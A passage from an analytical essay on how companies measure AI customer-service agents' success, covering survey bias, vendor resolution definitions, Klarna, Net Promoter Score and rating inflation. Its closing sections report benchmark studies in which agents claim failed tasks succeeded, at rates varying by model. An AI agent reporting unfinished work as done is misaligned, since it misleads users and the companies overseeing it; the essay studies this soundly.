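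The comparison can fail when the version affects who answers. Suppose versions A and B have 10,000 users each, and A succeeds for 70% of them and B for 60%. With A, 5% of users answer whatever the outcome, which gives 350 "yes" answers and 150 "no" answers. With B, 5% of the users it helped also answer, but only 2% of the others do, because its failures are so tedious that most of those users close the window. That gives 300 "yes" answers and 80 "no" answers. The survey shows 70% success for A and 78.9% for B, so the company releases the worse agent.

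Randomization can't prevent differences in who responds, because users decide whether to respond after the company has assigned them to groups. Airbnb saw this effect when it chose at random which guests to offer its coupon. The group with the offer gave lower average ratings because the offer changed which guests wrote reviews.

In this example, comparing the two versions' response rates would reveal the problem. The rates are 5.0% for A and 3.8% for B, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance with 10,000 users each. Dividing the "yes" answers by all users, as Nosko and Tadelis did on eBay, would also rank the versions correctly, at 3.5% for A and 3.0% for B.

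Neither check is reliable on its own. If version B also ended its successful chats with a warm message that led 7% of those users to answer, it would get 420 "yes" answers and 80 "no" answers. Its response rate would be 5.0%, the same as A's. It would score 84% among those who answered and 4.2% among all users, beating A on both measures even though it still failed more often. To detect this, the company would have to check the outcomes of a random sample of tasks from each version, including tasks whose users never answered.

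## Published resolution rates and the treatment of silence

Many of the success rates that companies publish for customer service agents are calculated as a share of all conversations rather than from surveys. They include customers who would never fill in a survey, but the company has to decide how to count people who leave without saying whether their problem was solved.

Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, reports that 80% of customer sessions at the bank Lunar end without going to a human. That figure includes both customers whose problem the AI solved and customers who gave up. The bank also says that 70% of these sessions get its top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when human staff answered everything. The 70% is probably a share of the ratings given, since it is unlikely that so many customers left one.

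### How vendors define a resolution

Intercom counts a resolution in two cases, as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "OK thanks", and assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Assumed resolutions include customers who leave because the answer frustrated them, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them to a representative. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the resolution, even in a later billing period.

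Intercom's rules for counting resolutions depend heavily on what Fin wrote last. Intercom records a resolution if the customer stops replying after Fin guesses wrong, but not after Fin asks a clarifying question. With one optional setting, it also counts as resolved some conversations in which the customer asked for a representative but stopped replying when Fin requested more details.

After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, Zendesk has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk calls the conversation a "verified resolution" if it passes and a "contained resolution" if it doesn't. This is stricter than counting all silence as success, but the model reads only the text of the conversation.

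SparrowDesk (2026), another vendor, waits 24 hours even after a customer writes "thank you", which gives the customer time to find out whether the fix worked.

Sierra agrees the criteria for success with each client in advance, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. The result it charges for may be a resolved conversation, an extra sale or a "saved cancellation". In the last case, the customer may have contacted the agent to cancel, so the client's success could be an outcome the user didn't want.

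A customer can also return through a channel that the vendor doesn't link to the first conversation. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, points out that Intercom's correction misses people who read Fin's answer, find it unhelpful and send an email three days later. evidueMaker was considering building a product to audit such cases. Another forum user suggests matching records by customer, flagging anyone who uses another channel within 72 hours or seven days, and reading a sample to see who had the same problem.

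### Three definitions applied to the same month

Suppose that in the month with 10,000 tasks, 2,500 customers ask for more help or for a representative, 2,000 confirm in the chat that the agent helped, and 5,500 leave after its answer without replying. A language model accepts all 2,000 confirmed conversations and 3,600 of the silent ones.

| What counts as a resolution | Conversations | Resolution rate |
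|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms | 2,000 | 20% |
| The customer doesn't ask for more help, and a model judges the request resolved | 5,600 | 56% |
| The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more help | 7,500 | 75% |

The survey for the same month still shows 85%. If every confirmation is correct and all 2,500 customers who asked for help had failed tasks, the true success rate is between 20% and 75%. Counting every silent customer as a success gives the top of that range.

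Zendesk switched from the second definition to the third on May 18, 2026. As Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) sets out, the old rate was

verified / (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified)

and the new rate is

(contained + verified) / (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified)

Unassisted conversations are those with only small talk or system replies. In the example, 1,900 conversations are contained, so the switch raises the rate from 56% to 75%. Zendesk warned clients that their rates might rise. It argued that the old categories were created before agents became more capable and no longer captured the agents' value, and that clients had been unsure which categories they were paying for. It is also recalculating up to two years of past conversations, which keeps the trend on a client's dashboard consistent, but a rate that a company published in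 April is still not comparable with one it published in June.

The rules for returning customers have a smaller effect here. Suppose 800 of the 7,500 customers come back with the same problem, 300 of them in the same conversation and 500 by phone or email. Removing only the 300 gives a resolution rate of 72%, and removing all 800 gives 67%.

A company can also raise the rate by changing which conversations the agent receives. If it sends 2,000 difficult ones straight to representatives, and 1,500 of those would have ended in a request for help, the agent is left with 7,000 resolutions in 8,000 conversations, or 87.5%. One Fin client describes keeping Fin away from its most important customers and from people who only wrote in with requests it couldn't handle. That is probably good service, but it makes the agent look better than if it dealt with everyone.

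### What clients found when they checked

Some clients have read the conversations that their vendor counted as resolved. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) looked at four weeks of tickets at a company that makes photography equipment for theme parks and museums. Intercom had marked 16 of 40 tickets as resolved by Fin, a rate of 40%, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. That leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts).

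In evidueMaker's thread, a client with about 2,000 conversations a month reported a much better experience, with audits usually finding only a handful of false resolutions. The client blamed most of these on customers who ignored good instructions or disliked a correct answer. Customers who ignored the instructions may still have had an unsolved problem, and a measure of task success would count those conversations as failures even if the agent did nothing wrong.

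A client commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* wrote that about 30% of the 100 tickets they had looked at were not really resolved. The complaint concerned automatic replies that suggest help articles. Under the earlier rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, such a ticket could count as resolved if the customer clicked on an article and neither the customer nor a representative replied within 72 hours. The client pointed out that representatives may take longer than that to answer in busy seasons. A backlog of unanswered customers could therefore raise the resolution rate.

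Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports a lower rate of false successes. Nearly one in seven interactions that looked successful in the logs had failed the user. The failures include answers that were too slow, too wordy or too hard to verify, so some of these users may eventually have got what they needed.

These audits show that false resolutions can cause a large error in a particular client's resolution rate, and that reading a few dozen conversations is enough to notice it. They can't be used to estimate how common false resolutions are overall, because people with a grievance are more likely to post on a forum and every auditor used a different standard.

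### Payment per resolution

Fin costs $0.99 per resolution. In the example, Intercom would earn $7,425 for the month under its own definition and $1,980 if it charged only for confirmed resolutions. Intercom therefore has a conflict of interest, because it writes the definition and earns more when the definition is broad. Siena, a competitor that charges per conversation, says clients have told it that they don't trust what vendors call a resolution, though Siena has an obvious interest in saying so.

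Intercom also has a financial stake in the rate. On Fin's website, it promises $1 million to clients in a programme for high-volume customers if they don't reach a resolution rate of 65%. The average across all clients was 67% in March 2026, according to Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026).

Vendors argue that payment by result aligns their interests with their clients'. Sierra contrasts it with software licences, which a client pays for whether or not anyone uses the software. A vendor that earns nothing when its agent fails has a strong reason to improve the agent. Both Sierra and Intercom generally don't charge when a customer asks for a human. Intercom also cancels the charge when a customer returns to the conversation, which gives it a reason to care whether the answer worked.

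There are practical reasons for counting silence too. Few people fill in surveys, and many don't thank a chatbot. One Fin client put its confirmed resolution rate at close to 30%, so a vendor paid only for confirmed resolutions might go unpaid for much of its successful work.

Clients could also exploit a stricter rule. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) relays Intercom's explanation that a client's staff could avoid the charge by stepping in after every correct answer, before the customer could click "That helped". Intercom therefore counts a resolution even when a representative takes over, as long as Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

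bosbeest objects that this penalizes staff who step in because Fin is wrong. During a server failure, the company's staff already knew what the problem was and wrote to affected customers straight away, but paid about a dollar for each reply. They could have avoided the charge by letting stressed customers work through useless suggestions until they asked for a person. In May 2025 Intercom announced at an event that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but about two weeks later it said the announcement had been a mistake.

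Zendesk partly separates its billing from its headline resolution rate. It charges for verified resolutions but not for contained ones, so it earns nothing directly when a user goes silent and its model classifies the conversation as unsuccessful. However, Zendesk also runs the model that determines which conversations are billable. Clients of either Zendesk or Intercom can audit their bills, because Zendesk shows them the category and reason for each conversation and Intercom lets them look up every conversation it charged for.

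Outsiders who see only the published rate can't do this, and they may have the wrong definition of a resolution. For example, Stripe handles Intercom's billing, but its *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says the charge applies only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Under Intercom's current rules, the charge also applies when the customer doesn't reply to the answer.

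### Klarna

On February 27, 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced the results of its customer service assistant's first month. The assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. OpenAI also lists the claims that customers were as satisfied as with human representatives, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time representatives.

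In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, cited satisfaction and repeat inquiries when asked how the company measured success. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of task success than satisfaction because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though some customers may have given up instead of asking again.

Equal satisfaction doesn't show that the assistant was as good as the representatives, because they probably handled different kinds of problems. Siemiatkowski told CBS that customers could still speak to a human and that those who chose the chatbot were very happy with it. In an invented example, representatives satisfy 80% of customers with simple problems and 65% of those with complex ones, while the assistant satisfies 75% and 50%. If 90% of the assistant's conversations and 50% of the representatives'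 are simple, both satisfy 72.5% of their customers overall, even though the assistant is worse at each kind of problem. Only figures broken down by type of task could rule this out.

The comparison may also have set a low bar. Klarna's representatives worked for outside contractors. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski later said such workers had historically had limited knowledge of the product and followed rigid templates.

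In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been too dominant a factor in how Klarna organized the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Klarna wanted customers always to have the option of talking to a human. It had started a pilot with two new remote customer service workers, and planned eventually to replace its few thousand outsourced representatives with people hired this way.

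Klarna did not say that the assistant had failed, though many readers took this as an admission that it had. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelance workers, still wasn't replacing employees who left. March reports that by later that month the assistant was doing the work of 800 people. Siemiatkowski said that AI often handled basic tasks more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied with a skilled representative.

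His remark about lower quality may have referred to the outsourced representatives as much as to the assistant, since they were the people Klarna planned to replace. In the interview he gave no satisfaction figures and did not withdraw the 2024 claim.

Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI* went further, concluding that the assistant had been doing the work of 700 very bad representatives, but this was an interpretation of the same quotation. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant himself and, Ivanova reports, found it "underwhelming" because it recited the documentation and quickly passed him to a human, though it didn't make things up. His test fits the idea that the assistant mostly dealt with easy questions, but it was one person's experience.

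Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and to $203 million in 2024. The newsletter Fintech Takes, which took these figures from Klarna's share prospectus, suggests that AI may have contributed less to the savings than Klarna implied. However, costs could have stopped falling without the assistant, and they don't measure service quality. The public evidence doesn't show whether the satisfaction claim was wrong, or was accurate but hid poor results on harder problems.

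### What a published rate must disclose

Some industry analysts want companies to look beyond whether a customer reached a human. Knight (2026), in *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, quotes Zeus Kerravala's view that companies should judge agents on whether they completed what the customer needed "across the full journey". Readers can't judge this from a resolution rate unless they know how the company counts silent and returning customers. Intercom publishes its definition, but its announcement of the 67% average doesn't include how many of those customers confirmed rather than left without replying.

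A reader needs the following information to interpret a published rate:

- **The definition of success**, with separate figures for customers who confirmed, customers who left silently and conversations that a model judged resolved, and the date of any change in the definition.
- **The conversations included**, and which kinds of customer or problem never reached the agent.
- **The treatment of returning customers**, including how long the company waits and whether it can recognize someone who comes back by another channel.
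- **The survey details**, if the rate or an accompanying satisfaction score uses one: the question, the response rate and, for comparisons with representatives, the mix of tasks on each side.
- **The outcome checks**, if any: how many tasks the company checked, how it chose them and how many of the supposed successes had failed.
- **The financial interest** of whoever wrote the definition or judged the conversations.

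## What the question asks, and the case of the Net Promoter Score

A self-reported success rate also depends on which question users are asked. A resolution question is about one event, a satisfaction question is about the whole experience, and a recommendation question is about the company, including its prices. If an airline cancels a customer's flight and its agent refunds her within five minutes, she may truthfully answer that the agent solved her problem but that she would never recommend the airline. If the airline judged the agent by her second answer, it would be blaming the agent for the cancellation.

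### Labels, yes-saying and timing

Even when two surveys ask about the same thing, the answer options they offer can change the result. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a randomized trial on an online labour market where clients hire freelancers. At the end of a job, clients saw one of several versions of an extra rating question. The answer options were numbers in some versions and, in others, phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired" or adjectives such as "Fantastic!" On the numerical scale, 80.6% of freelancers got the top rating, compared with under 35.8% on the verbal scales.

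Because the platform assigned the versions at random, the quality of the work should have been about the same in each group. A company that counted only top ratings as successes could therefore have reported a success rate of about 81% or less than 36%, depending on the version, for work of similar quality. Garg and Johari think that clients have come to give five stars to anything acceptable and use the lower ratings to show how unacceptable the rest is.

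They also found that clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire a freelancer after giving the top verbal rating than after giving the top number. Part of that difference arises because clients give the top verbal rating less often. If one freelancer in three gets the top rating instead of four in five, those who get it will be better on average, even if the clients' opinions are no more accurate. But a rating that four-fifths of freelancers get can't distinguish the good ones from the excellent ones.

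Some people tend to answer "yes" to a yes/no question whatever it asks, perhaps to be polite or because it takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and rating scales largely avoid it. A company can estimate it by asking a random half of its users "Did the agent solve your problem?" and the other half "Is your problem still unsolved?" Suppose 85% say "yes" to the first question and 25% to the second. If everyone answered according to the facts, the two shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 110%, so about 10% of users would have said "yes" to either question. Excluding those users, 75 of every 90 report a solved problem, or 83%.

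This calculation assumes that nobody says "no" to everything and that users don't misread the negative question. Acquiescence adds less than two points here, but it adds more to a bad agent's score. If only 40% of the other users reported a solved problem, the same 10% would add six points.

The timing of the survey affects the score because customers learn more after the chat ends. In the earlier example, 80% of the answered tasks had succeeded but 85% of users said "yes", including 45% of those whose tasks had failed. Suppose those tasks were refunds and the company had waited a week before asking, so that customers could check their bank accounts. Perhaps only 10% of those without a refund would then say "yes", which would bring the overall score down to 78%. The delay would lower the score by seven points even though the agent had not changed. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench*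 changed their verdicts in a similar way once they saw what had happened on the site.

Fewer people may answer a later survey, and some will have forgotten the details. A company that wants to follow a trend should at least keep the delay the same each time.

### How the Net Promoter Score works

The recommendation question became popular through Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company. In *The One Number You Need to Grow* (Harvard Business Review, 2003), he argued that companies' satisfaction surveys measured the wrong thing, and that willingness to recommend was usually the best predictor of revenue growth. He had spent two years comparing answers to various survey questions with customers' purchases and referrals. According to MeasuringU, a research firm, the recommendation question was the best or second-best predictor in 11 of his 14 cases.

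Reichheld's evidence about company growth was weaker. He compared scores from 2001 and 2002 with sales growth between 1999 and 2002, so much of the growth had happened before anyone answered the survey. Growth may also raise scores, for example if a growing company can afford better service. *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) adds that Reichheld seems to have analysed only about 50 companies and published graphs for just 14 of them.

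Reichheld called customers who answer 9 or 10 promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 detractors. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to +100.

*Customer mindset metrics* (Baehre, O'Dwyer and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual academic objections to this calculation: the cut-off points are arbitrary, the score leaves out part of the sample, and eleven possible answers are reduced to three. A customer's answer can rise from 0 to 6, a large change of opinion, without changing the score. If every customer went from 7 to 8, the score would stay at 0, but if they all then went from 8 to 9, it would rise to +100.

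Subtracting one percentage from the other loses more information. A company with 40% promoters and 20% detractors scores +20, and so does one with 60% promoters and 40% detractors, although the second has twice the share of unhappy customers and nobody in the middle. A company that scores +20 could have anywhere from 0% to 40% detractors.

The two companies' scores also differ in precision. To see why, count each promoter as +1, each passive as 0 and each detractor as −1. If p is the share of promoters and d the share of detractors, the average of these numbers is p − d, which is the Net Promoter Score written as a fraction. Their squares are 1 for promoters and detractors and 0 for passives, so the average square is p + d. The variance of one answer is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing by the number of answers, n, gives the variance of the score:

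variance = (p + d − (p − d)²) / n

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 40% | 60% |
| Passives | 40% | 0% |
| Detractors | 20% | 40% |
| Net Promoter Score | +20 | +20 |
| Variance of one answer | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Margin of error with 500 answers | 6.6 points | 8.6 points |

These margins are wider than the three points for a yes/no question with 500 answers, partly because NPS has a range of 200 points instead of 100. When a company compares two months, both scores have sampling error. With 500 answers each time, a change of less than about 9 points for the first company, or 12 for the second, could easily be chance. Reichheld reported in *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that a 12-point rise went with a doubling of a company's growth rate on average. Two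 surveys of 500 people might be just large enough to detect a rise of that size.

The grouping would matter less if the score did what Reichheld said it did.

### Does it predict growth?

Morgan and Rego (2006), in *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics*, compared six customer measures with six measures of business performance for 80 companies between 1994 and 2000, allowing for differences between companies and industries. A summary of their findings, *morgan rego study results* (2006), lists average satisfaction as the best predictor. It was a statistically significant predictor of all six performance measures, and explained between 5% of the variance in operating cash flow and 16% in market share. Morgan and Rego concluded that "net promoters" had little or no value for predicting financial results.

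But as Lundmark and colleagues point out, the survey asked these customers whether they had discussed their experiences with anyone and whether they had complained. It did not ask how likely they were to recommend anything. In their reply, *Net promoter, recommendations, and business performance*, Keiningham and colleagues object that people can talk about a company without praising or criticizing it, so the data can't show whether NPS works. They accept that Morgan and Rego's other results, including those on satisfaction, are important.

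Keiningham and colleagues had published their own test in 2007, using 21 Norwegian companies. They found no significant relationship between NPS and revenue growth, but their version of the question had 10 options instead of 11, and they had at most four companies in any industry. With four companies, even a correlation of 0.94 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. They found no significant relationship between satisfaction and growth either, so they may have had too little data to detect one for any measure. Their other finding is harder for Reichheld to dismiss, because it used the parts of his own data that he had published as graphs. In those data, NPS did not predict growth significantly better than other measures of satisfaction.

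Lundmark and colleagues asked Reichheld's exact question in five online surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015, which gave them 53 observations of 30 companies. Using Reichheld's measure of growth, which averages three years, they estimated that a company with the highest possible score would grow 15 points a year faster than one with the lowest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). For growth in the year after the survey, the estimate was negative and even less certain (p = 0.60). New cut-offs, clearer labels and shorter scales didn't reliably help. Neither did keeping all eleven answers separate, so the information lost by grouping them was apparently not why NPS predicted growth poorly here.

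The paper's title somewhat overstates this evidence. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about −7 to +37 points of growth for the full 200-point difference in NPS. A company that raised its score by 20 points might therefore grow anywhere from slightly slower to nearly four points a year faster, and the upper figure would be a large effect. Satisfaction and liking for the company did not predict growth in the same data.

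Lundmark and colleagues got a more promising result when they also asked how many times customers had recommended the company in the past. The answers predicted growth in the following year (p < 0.01). The researchers tried many combinations of question and growth period, so this result may be a fluke. But people plausibly report what they have done more accurately than they predict what they will do. *Taking the measure of net promoter score* found that, for most but not all types of product, scores corresponded to the word of mouth people reported.

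NPS predicts sales growth better in data on American sportswear. From 2013 to 2017, a market research firm collected 193,220 ratings of seven brands from 38,644 people aged 16 to 30, including people who had not recently bought the brand they were rating. When a brand's score among all these potential customers rose by one point, its sales growth in the next quarter was about 1.5 percentage points higher. A high score did not predict growth unless it was rising, and a rise did not predict growth two or three quarters later.

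So NPS can sometimes predict sales, which much of the academic literature had denied, but Reichheld's 2003 claim was broader. Adding NPS to a model of sales growth raised its adjusted R² (roughly, the share of variation it explains) only from 32.2% to 35.0%, and a question about whether people would consider buying the brand did just as well. Each brand got around 1,400 ratings a quarter, giving a margin of error of four or five points, so no brand could have reliably detected a one-point rise in its own score.

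Scores from current customers alone did not predict growth at all. A company that asks the recommendation question after a chat with its agent surveys only current customers.

### Reichheld's reply

Reichheld agrees that many published scores are unreliable, but he blames the way companies use them. In *Net Promoter 3.0* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), he, Darci Darnell and Maureen Burns complain that companies tied frontline staff's bonuses to the score, and that staff then cared more about the number than about learning to serve customers better. Their examples include pleading ("I'll lose my job if you don't rate me a 10"), bribery (free oil changes for a 10) and manipulation (never surveying customers whose claims the company had denied). They also say that companies often publish a score without disclosing which customers they surveyed or how many replied.

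Reichheld had once been more relaxed about bonuses. Chief Marketer asked him in an early interview, *Reichheld's New Metric*, which companies were doing it right, and he named General Electric, where NPS determined 20% of executive bonuses. Executives don't plead with customers themselves, but they can pressure the people who do.

In defence of the score, Reichheld and his co-authors cite 11 public companies that he and Rob Markey had praised in an earlier book. Over the following decade, these companies' median return to shareholders was five times the American median. Reichheld and Markey chose the companies before these returns came in, which strengthens the evidence. But 11 companies is a small sample, and the two men picked companies they already admired, which may have done well for reasons that had little to do with the score.

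They propose to supplement NPS with "earned growth", which is calculated from a company's accounts instead of surveys. WARC's *Beyond NPS* explains that earned growth counts revenue from returning customers and from new customers who were referred, but not from those the company won by advertising. Suppose a company had $10 million in revenue last year. This year, returning customers spend $9.2 million, referred customers $1.1 million and customers won by advertising $0.9 million. Total revenue has grown by 12%, but earned revenue is $10.3 million, so earned growth is 3%.

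Reichheld still sees a use for NPS as a softer measure, but he says in The FS Forum's *Net Promoter System creator on his new key metric* that "you need a hard metric for accountability". That is close to the argument for outcome checks. Goodman, a customer service consultant, replies that earned growth doesn't solve some of the most severe practical problems with NPS. Earned growth also requires a company to find out why each new customer came, which may mean asking them. Revenue is much harder to fake than a survey score, but it can't show whether an agent sent a particular refund.

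### Ratings that have consequences

Pleading works because customers know that a low score can hurt someone. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied how this affects ratings over time on the same labour market as Garg and Johari's trial. After each job, the employer could give the freelancer a public rating of up to five stars. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016. About 82% of employers left a rating over the platform's history, so dissatisfied employers not leaving ratings is unlikely to explain such a large change.

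To test whether the freelancers had simply got better, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on comments from early in the platform's history to predict the number of stars from an employer's written comments, then applied it to later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in 2006 to 4.86 in 2016, but the model predicted only 4.25 stars from the 2016 comments. About two-thirds of the rise was therefore inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars without being more satisfied. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The true share of inflation may be higher, because written praise can become inflated too.

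Employers were more candid in private. For a time, the platform also asked them whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project, and told them it would not share the answer with freelancers or other employers. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the same freelancer four or more stars.

Filippas and colleagues explain this by the cost of a bad rating. The freelancer loses future pay, and part of that loss comes back to the employer as complaints, lost cooperation or guilt. In their model, an employer who has had a bad experience still gives a good rating if

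b ≤ c × Δw

where b is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer would lose, and c is the fraction of that loss that the employer feels. A private answer costs the freelancer little or nothing, so Δw is close to zero and the employer tells the truth.

A change on the platform provided a test. In June 2014, the platform made its private question almost identical to the NPS question. It asked employers how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend the freelancer to a friend or colleague. In March 2015, the platform began to show freelancers' average scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new answers, so that freelancers couldn't work out who had given which score.

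The scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by an average of 0.13 points, which is small on a scale of 0 to 10, but it kept widening. Filippas and colleagues think employers mainly wanted to avoid harming freelancers, since freelancers couldn't identify who had marked them down. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that freelancers began telling employers how much the scores now mattered.

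Garg and Johari's verbal scales may slow this process. Their ratings did not inflate during the trial, whereas ratings on a new numerical scale on the same platform had risen by about 0.3 points out of 5 over a similar period. But the trial was too short to show whether "Fantastic!" would eventually mean "acceptable" too.

Users have less reason to be kind to an AI agent, which loses no pay when they give it one star. Filippas and colleagues expect ratings of products to inflate less for the same reason. The pressure could return if a human representative takes over the chat and the user thinks the survey will count against that person. (Whether an agent can earn higher ratings through its own manner is a separate matter.)

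### What carries over to a resolution question

A company that asks only "Did the agent solve your problem?" avoids the arithmetic problems of NPS. If 85% say "yes", 15% say "no", and no other mix of answers gives the same figure. NPS's failed revenue predictions are also irrelevant, because the company wants to know whether the task succeeded, not to forecast sales. It can test the answers by checking some outcomes. Like Lundmark and colleagues' question about past recommendations, a resolution question concerns something that has already happened.

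Reichheld's complaints about gaming do apply to the resolution rate. An insurer that never surveys customers whose claims it denied will raise its resolution rate as well as its NPS. A manager whose bonus depends on the resolution rate can raise it without pleading with anyone, by changing when the survey appears, who sees it or how it is worded. Acquiescence is a greater danger than with NPS, which has no "yes" to choose. Timing probably matters more too, because a refund that fails to arrive can turn a "yes" into a "no" within days, while a customer's opinion of a company may take months to change.

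Adding a third answer to a yes/no question can bring back the need for a cut-off. A customer who ordered three items and received two has no good answer to a yes/no question, so a company might reasonably add "partly" as an option. If 70% then answer "yes", 20% "partly" and 10% "no", the company can report a success rate of either 70% or 90%, depending on whether it counts "partly" as a success.

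## Whether users can tell that a task was done

To correct a reported success rate, a company needs to know how often its users recognize a success (sensitivity) and how often they recognize a failure (specificity). Researchers have measured both in a few settings, and their estimates of specificity range from about 30% to 86%. The estimates differ partly because users in some settings can see much more of the result before they answer.

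### What the user can see

Users can see some results immediately. If an agent is helping a user whose phone has lost its connection, the user can tell whether it works again. If they asked for an email of under 100 words, they can count the words.

Users can see other results but need expertise to judge them. A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease can read the summary, but can't tell whether it leaves out an important clause without reading the lease, and perhaps not even then. Often the user could check the work, but checking would take as long as doing the task themselves, which they wanted to avoid.

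Users discover some failures only after the chat ends. A customer does not learn that the agent failed to cancel a subscription until the next bill arrives, or that it failed to book a hotel until they reach the reception desk. People may also regret an agent's advice only after acting on it. A survey at the end of the chat therefore records these users' predictions of how things will turn out.

A single task can involve all of these. The user of a programming agent sees at once that the new program runs. They may need a specialist to notice that it stores passwords unsafely, and they may not find out until January that it mishandles the change of year. Their "yes" on the first day is good evidence only that the program runs. A company's specificity is therefore an average over its mix of tasks and changes when that mix changes.

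### How the agent's report affects the answer

Users who can't see the result of a task usually have to rely on what the agent tells them. They judge success more accurately when the agent admits its failures, because a customer who reads "I couldn't issue the refund" knows to report that the task failed. False successes, in which the agent reports a failed task as done, make users' judgments less accurate.

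Suppose users recognize 95% of the failures that an agent admits, but only 20% of those that it reports as successes. If m is the share of failures that it reports as successes, then

specificity = 0.95 × (1 − m) + 0.20 × m

Specificity is 72.5% when m is 30% and 50% when m is 60%. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and users recognize 95% of successes, an increase in m from 30% to 60% would raise the reported success rate from 74.8% to 81.5%, even though the agent completed no more tasks.

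*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents do this, using 9,876 published runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark that GAUGE also used. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check. A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". It labelled a run a false success if it found only the first kind, an honest failure if it found only the second, and ambiguous otherwise. A person who read 200 of the runs labelled false successes or honest failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

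The last column of this table gives the specificity of an imaginary user who believes the agent's last message and has no other information. The lower figure assumes that the user also takes ambiguous messages to mean the task succeeded.

| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | Specificity of a user who believes the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 38% to 55% |
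| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 28% to 53% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 79% to 97% |

(The paper gives both 47% and 48% for retail.)

The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between tasks. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking. With the users assumed above, and counting ambiguous messages as admissions, specificity would be about 85% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A company that switched models would have to measure its users' error rates again.

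Some of these false successes may not have deceived anyone, because a run also fails the check if the agent breaks the airline's policy. If an agent cancels a ticket against the rules and then says "your reservation has been cancelled", the run counts as a false success even though the message is true. A customer who then answered "yes" would be right about what happened.

### The AppWorld figure

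Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments. Agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the label doesn't depend on how a message is worded. Of 1,879 runs, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes.

Those 1,879 runs include only failures in which the agent recorded a status, and only from two of the benchmark's four agent designs. Advani left out the other two designs because they never record "fail", so their status carries no information. The two included designs also stopped without recording any status in 1,042 runs. If all of those count as failures too, the share of false successes falls to 49%.

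The same counts show how well the agents judged their own work. The two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those claims were false, while every "fail" was correct. Among runs where the agent recorded a status, that status therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 24% as a measure of task success. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy now.

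### Why the telecom tasks were different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has some control and can see whether the problem has gone away. If the agent announces a repair too early, the customer may say that the phone still doesn't work, and the agent then has to keep trying or admit that it hasn't fixed the problem.

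Advani thinks this independent check may suppress false success, but doesn't claim to have shown it. Only one set of tasks is of this kind, and it produced just 15 false successes. The program's list of phrases could also partly explain the result, because several of them concern refunds, orders and bookings, which fit the airline and retail tasks better than phone repair. The result is therefore weak evidence that false success is rarer where users can see the outcome.

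### Who else the wording misleads

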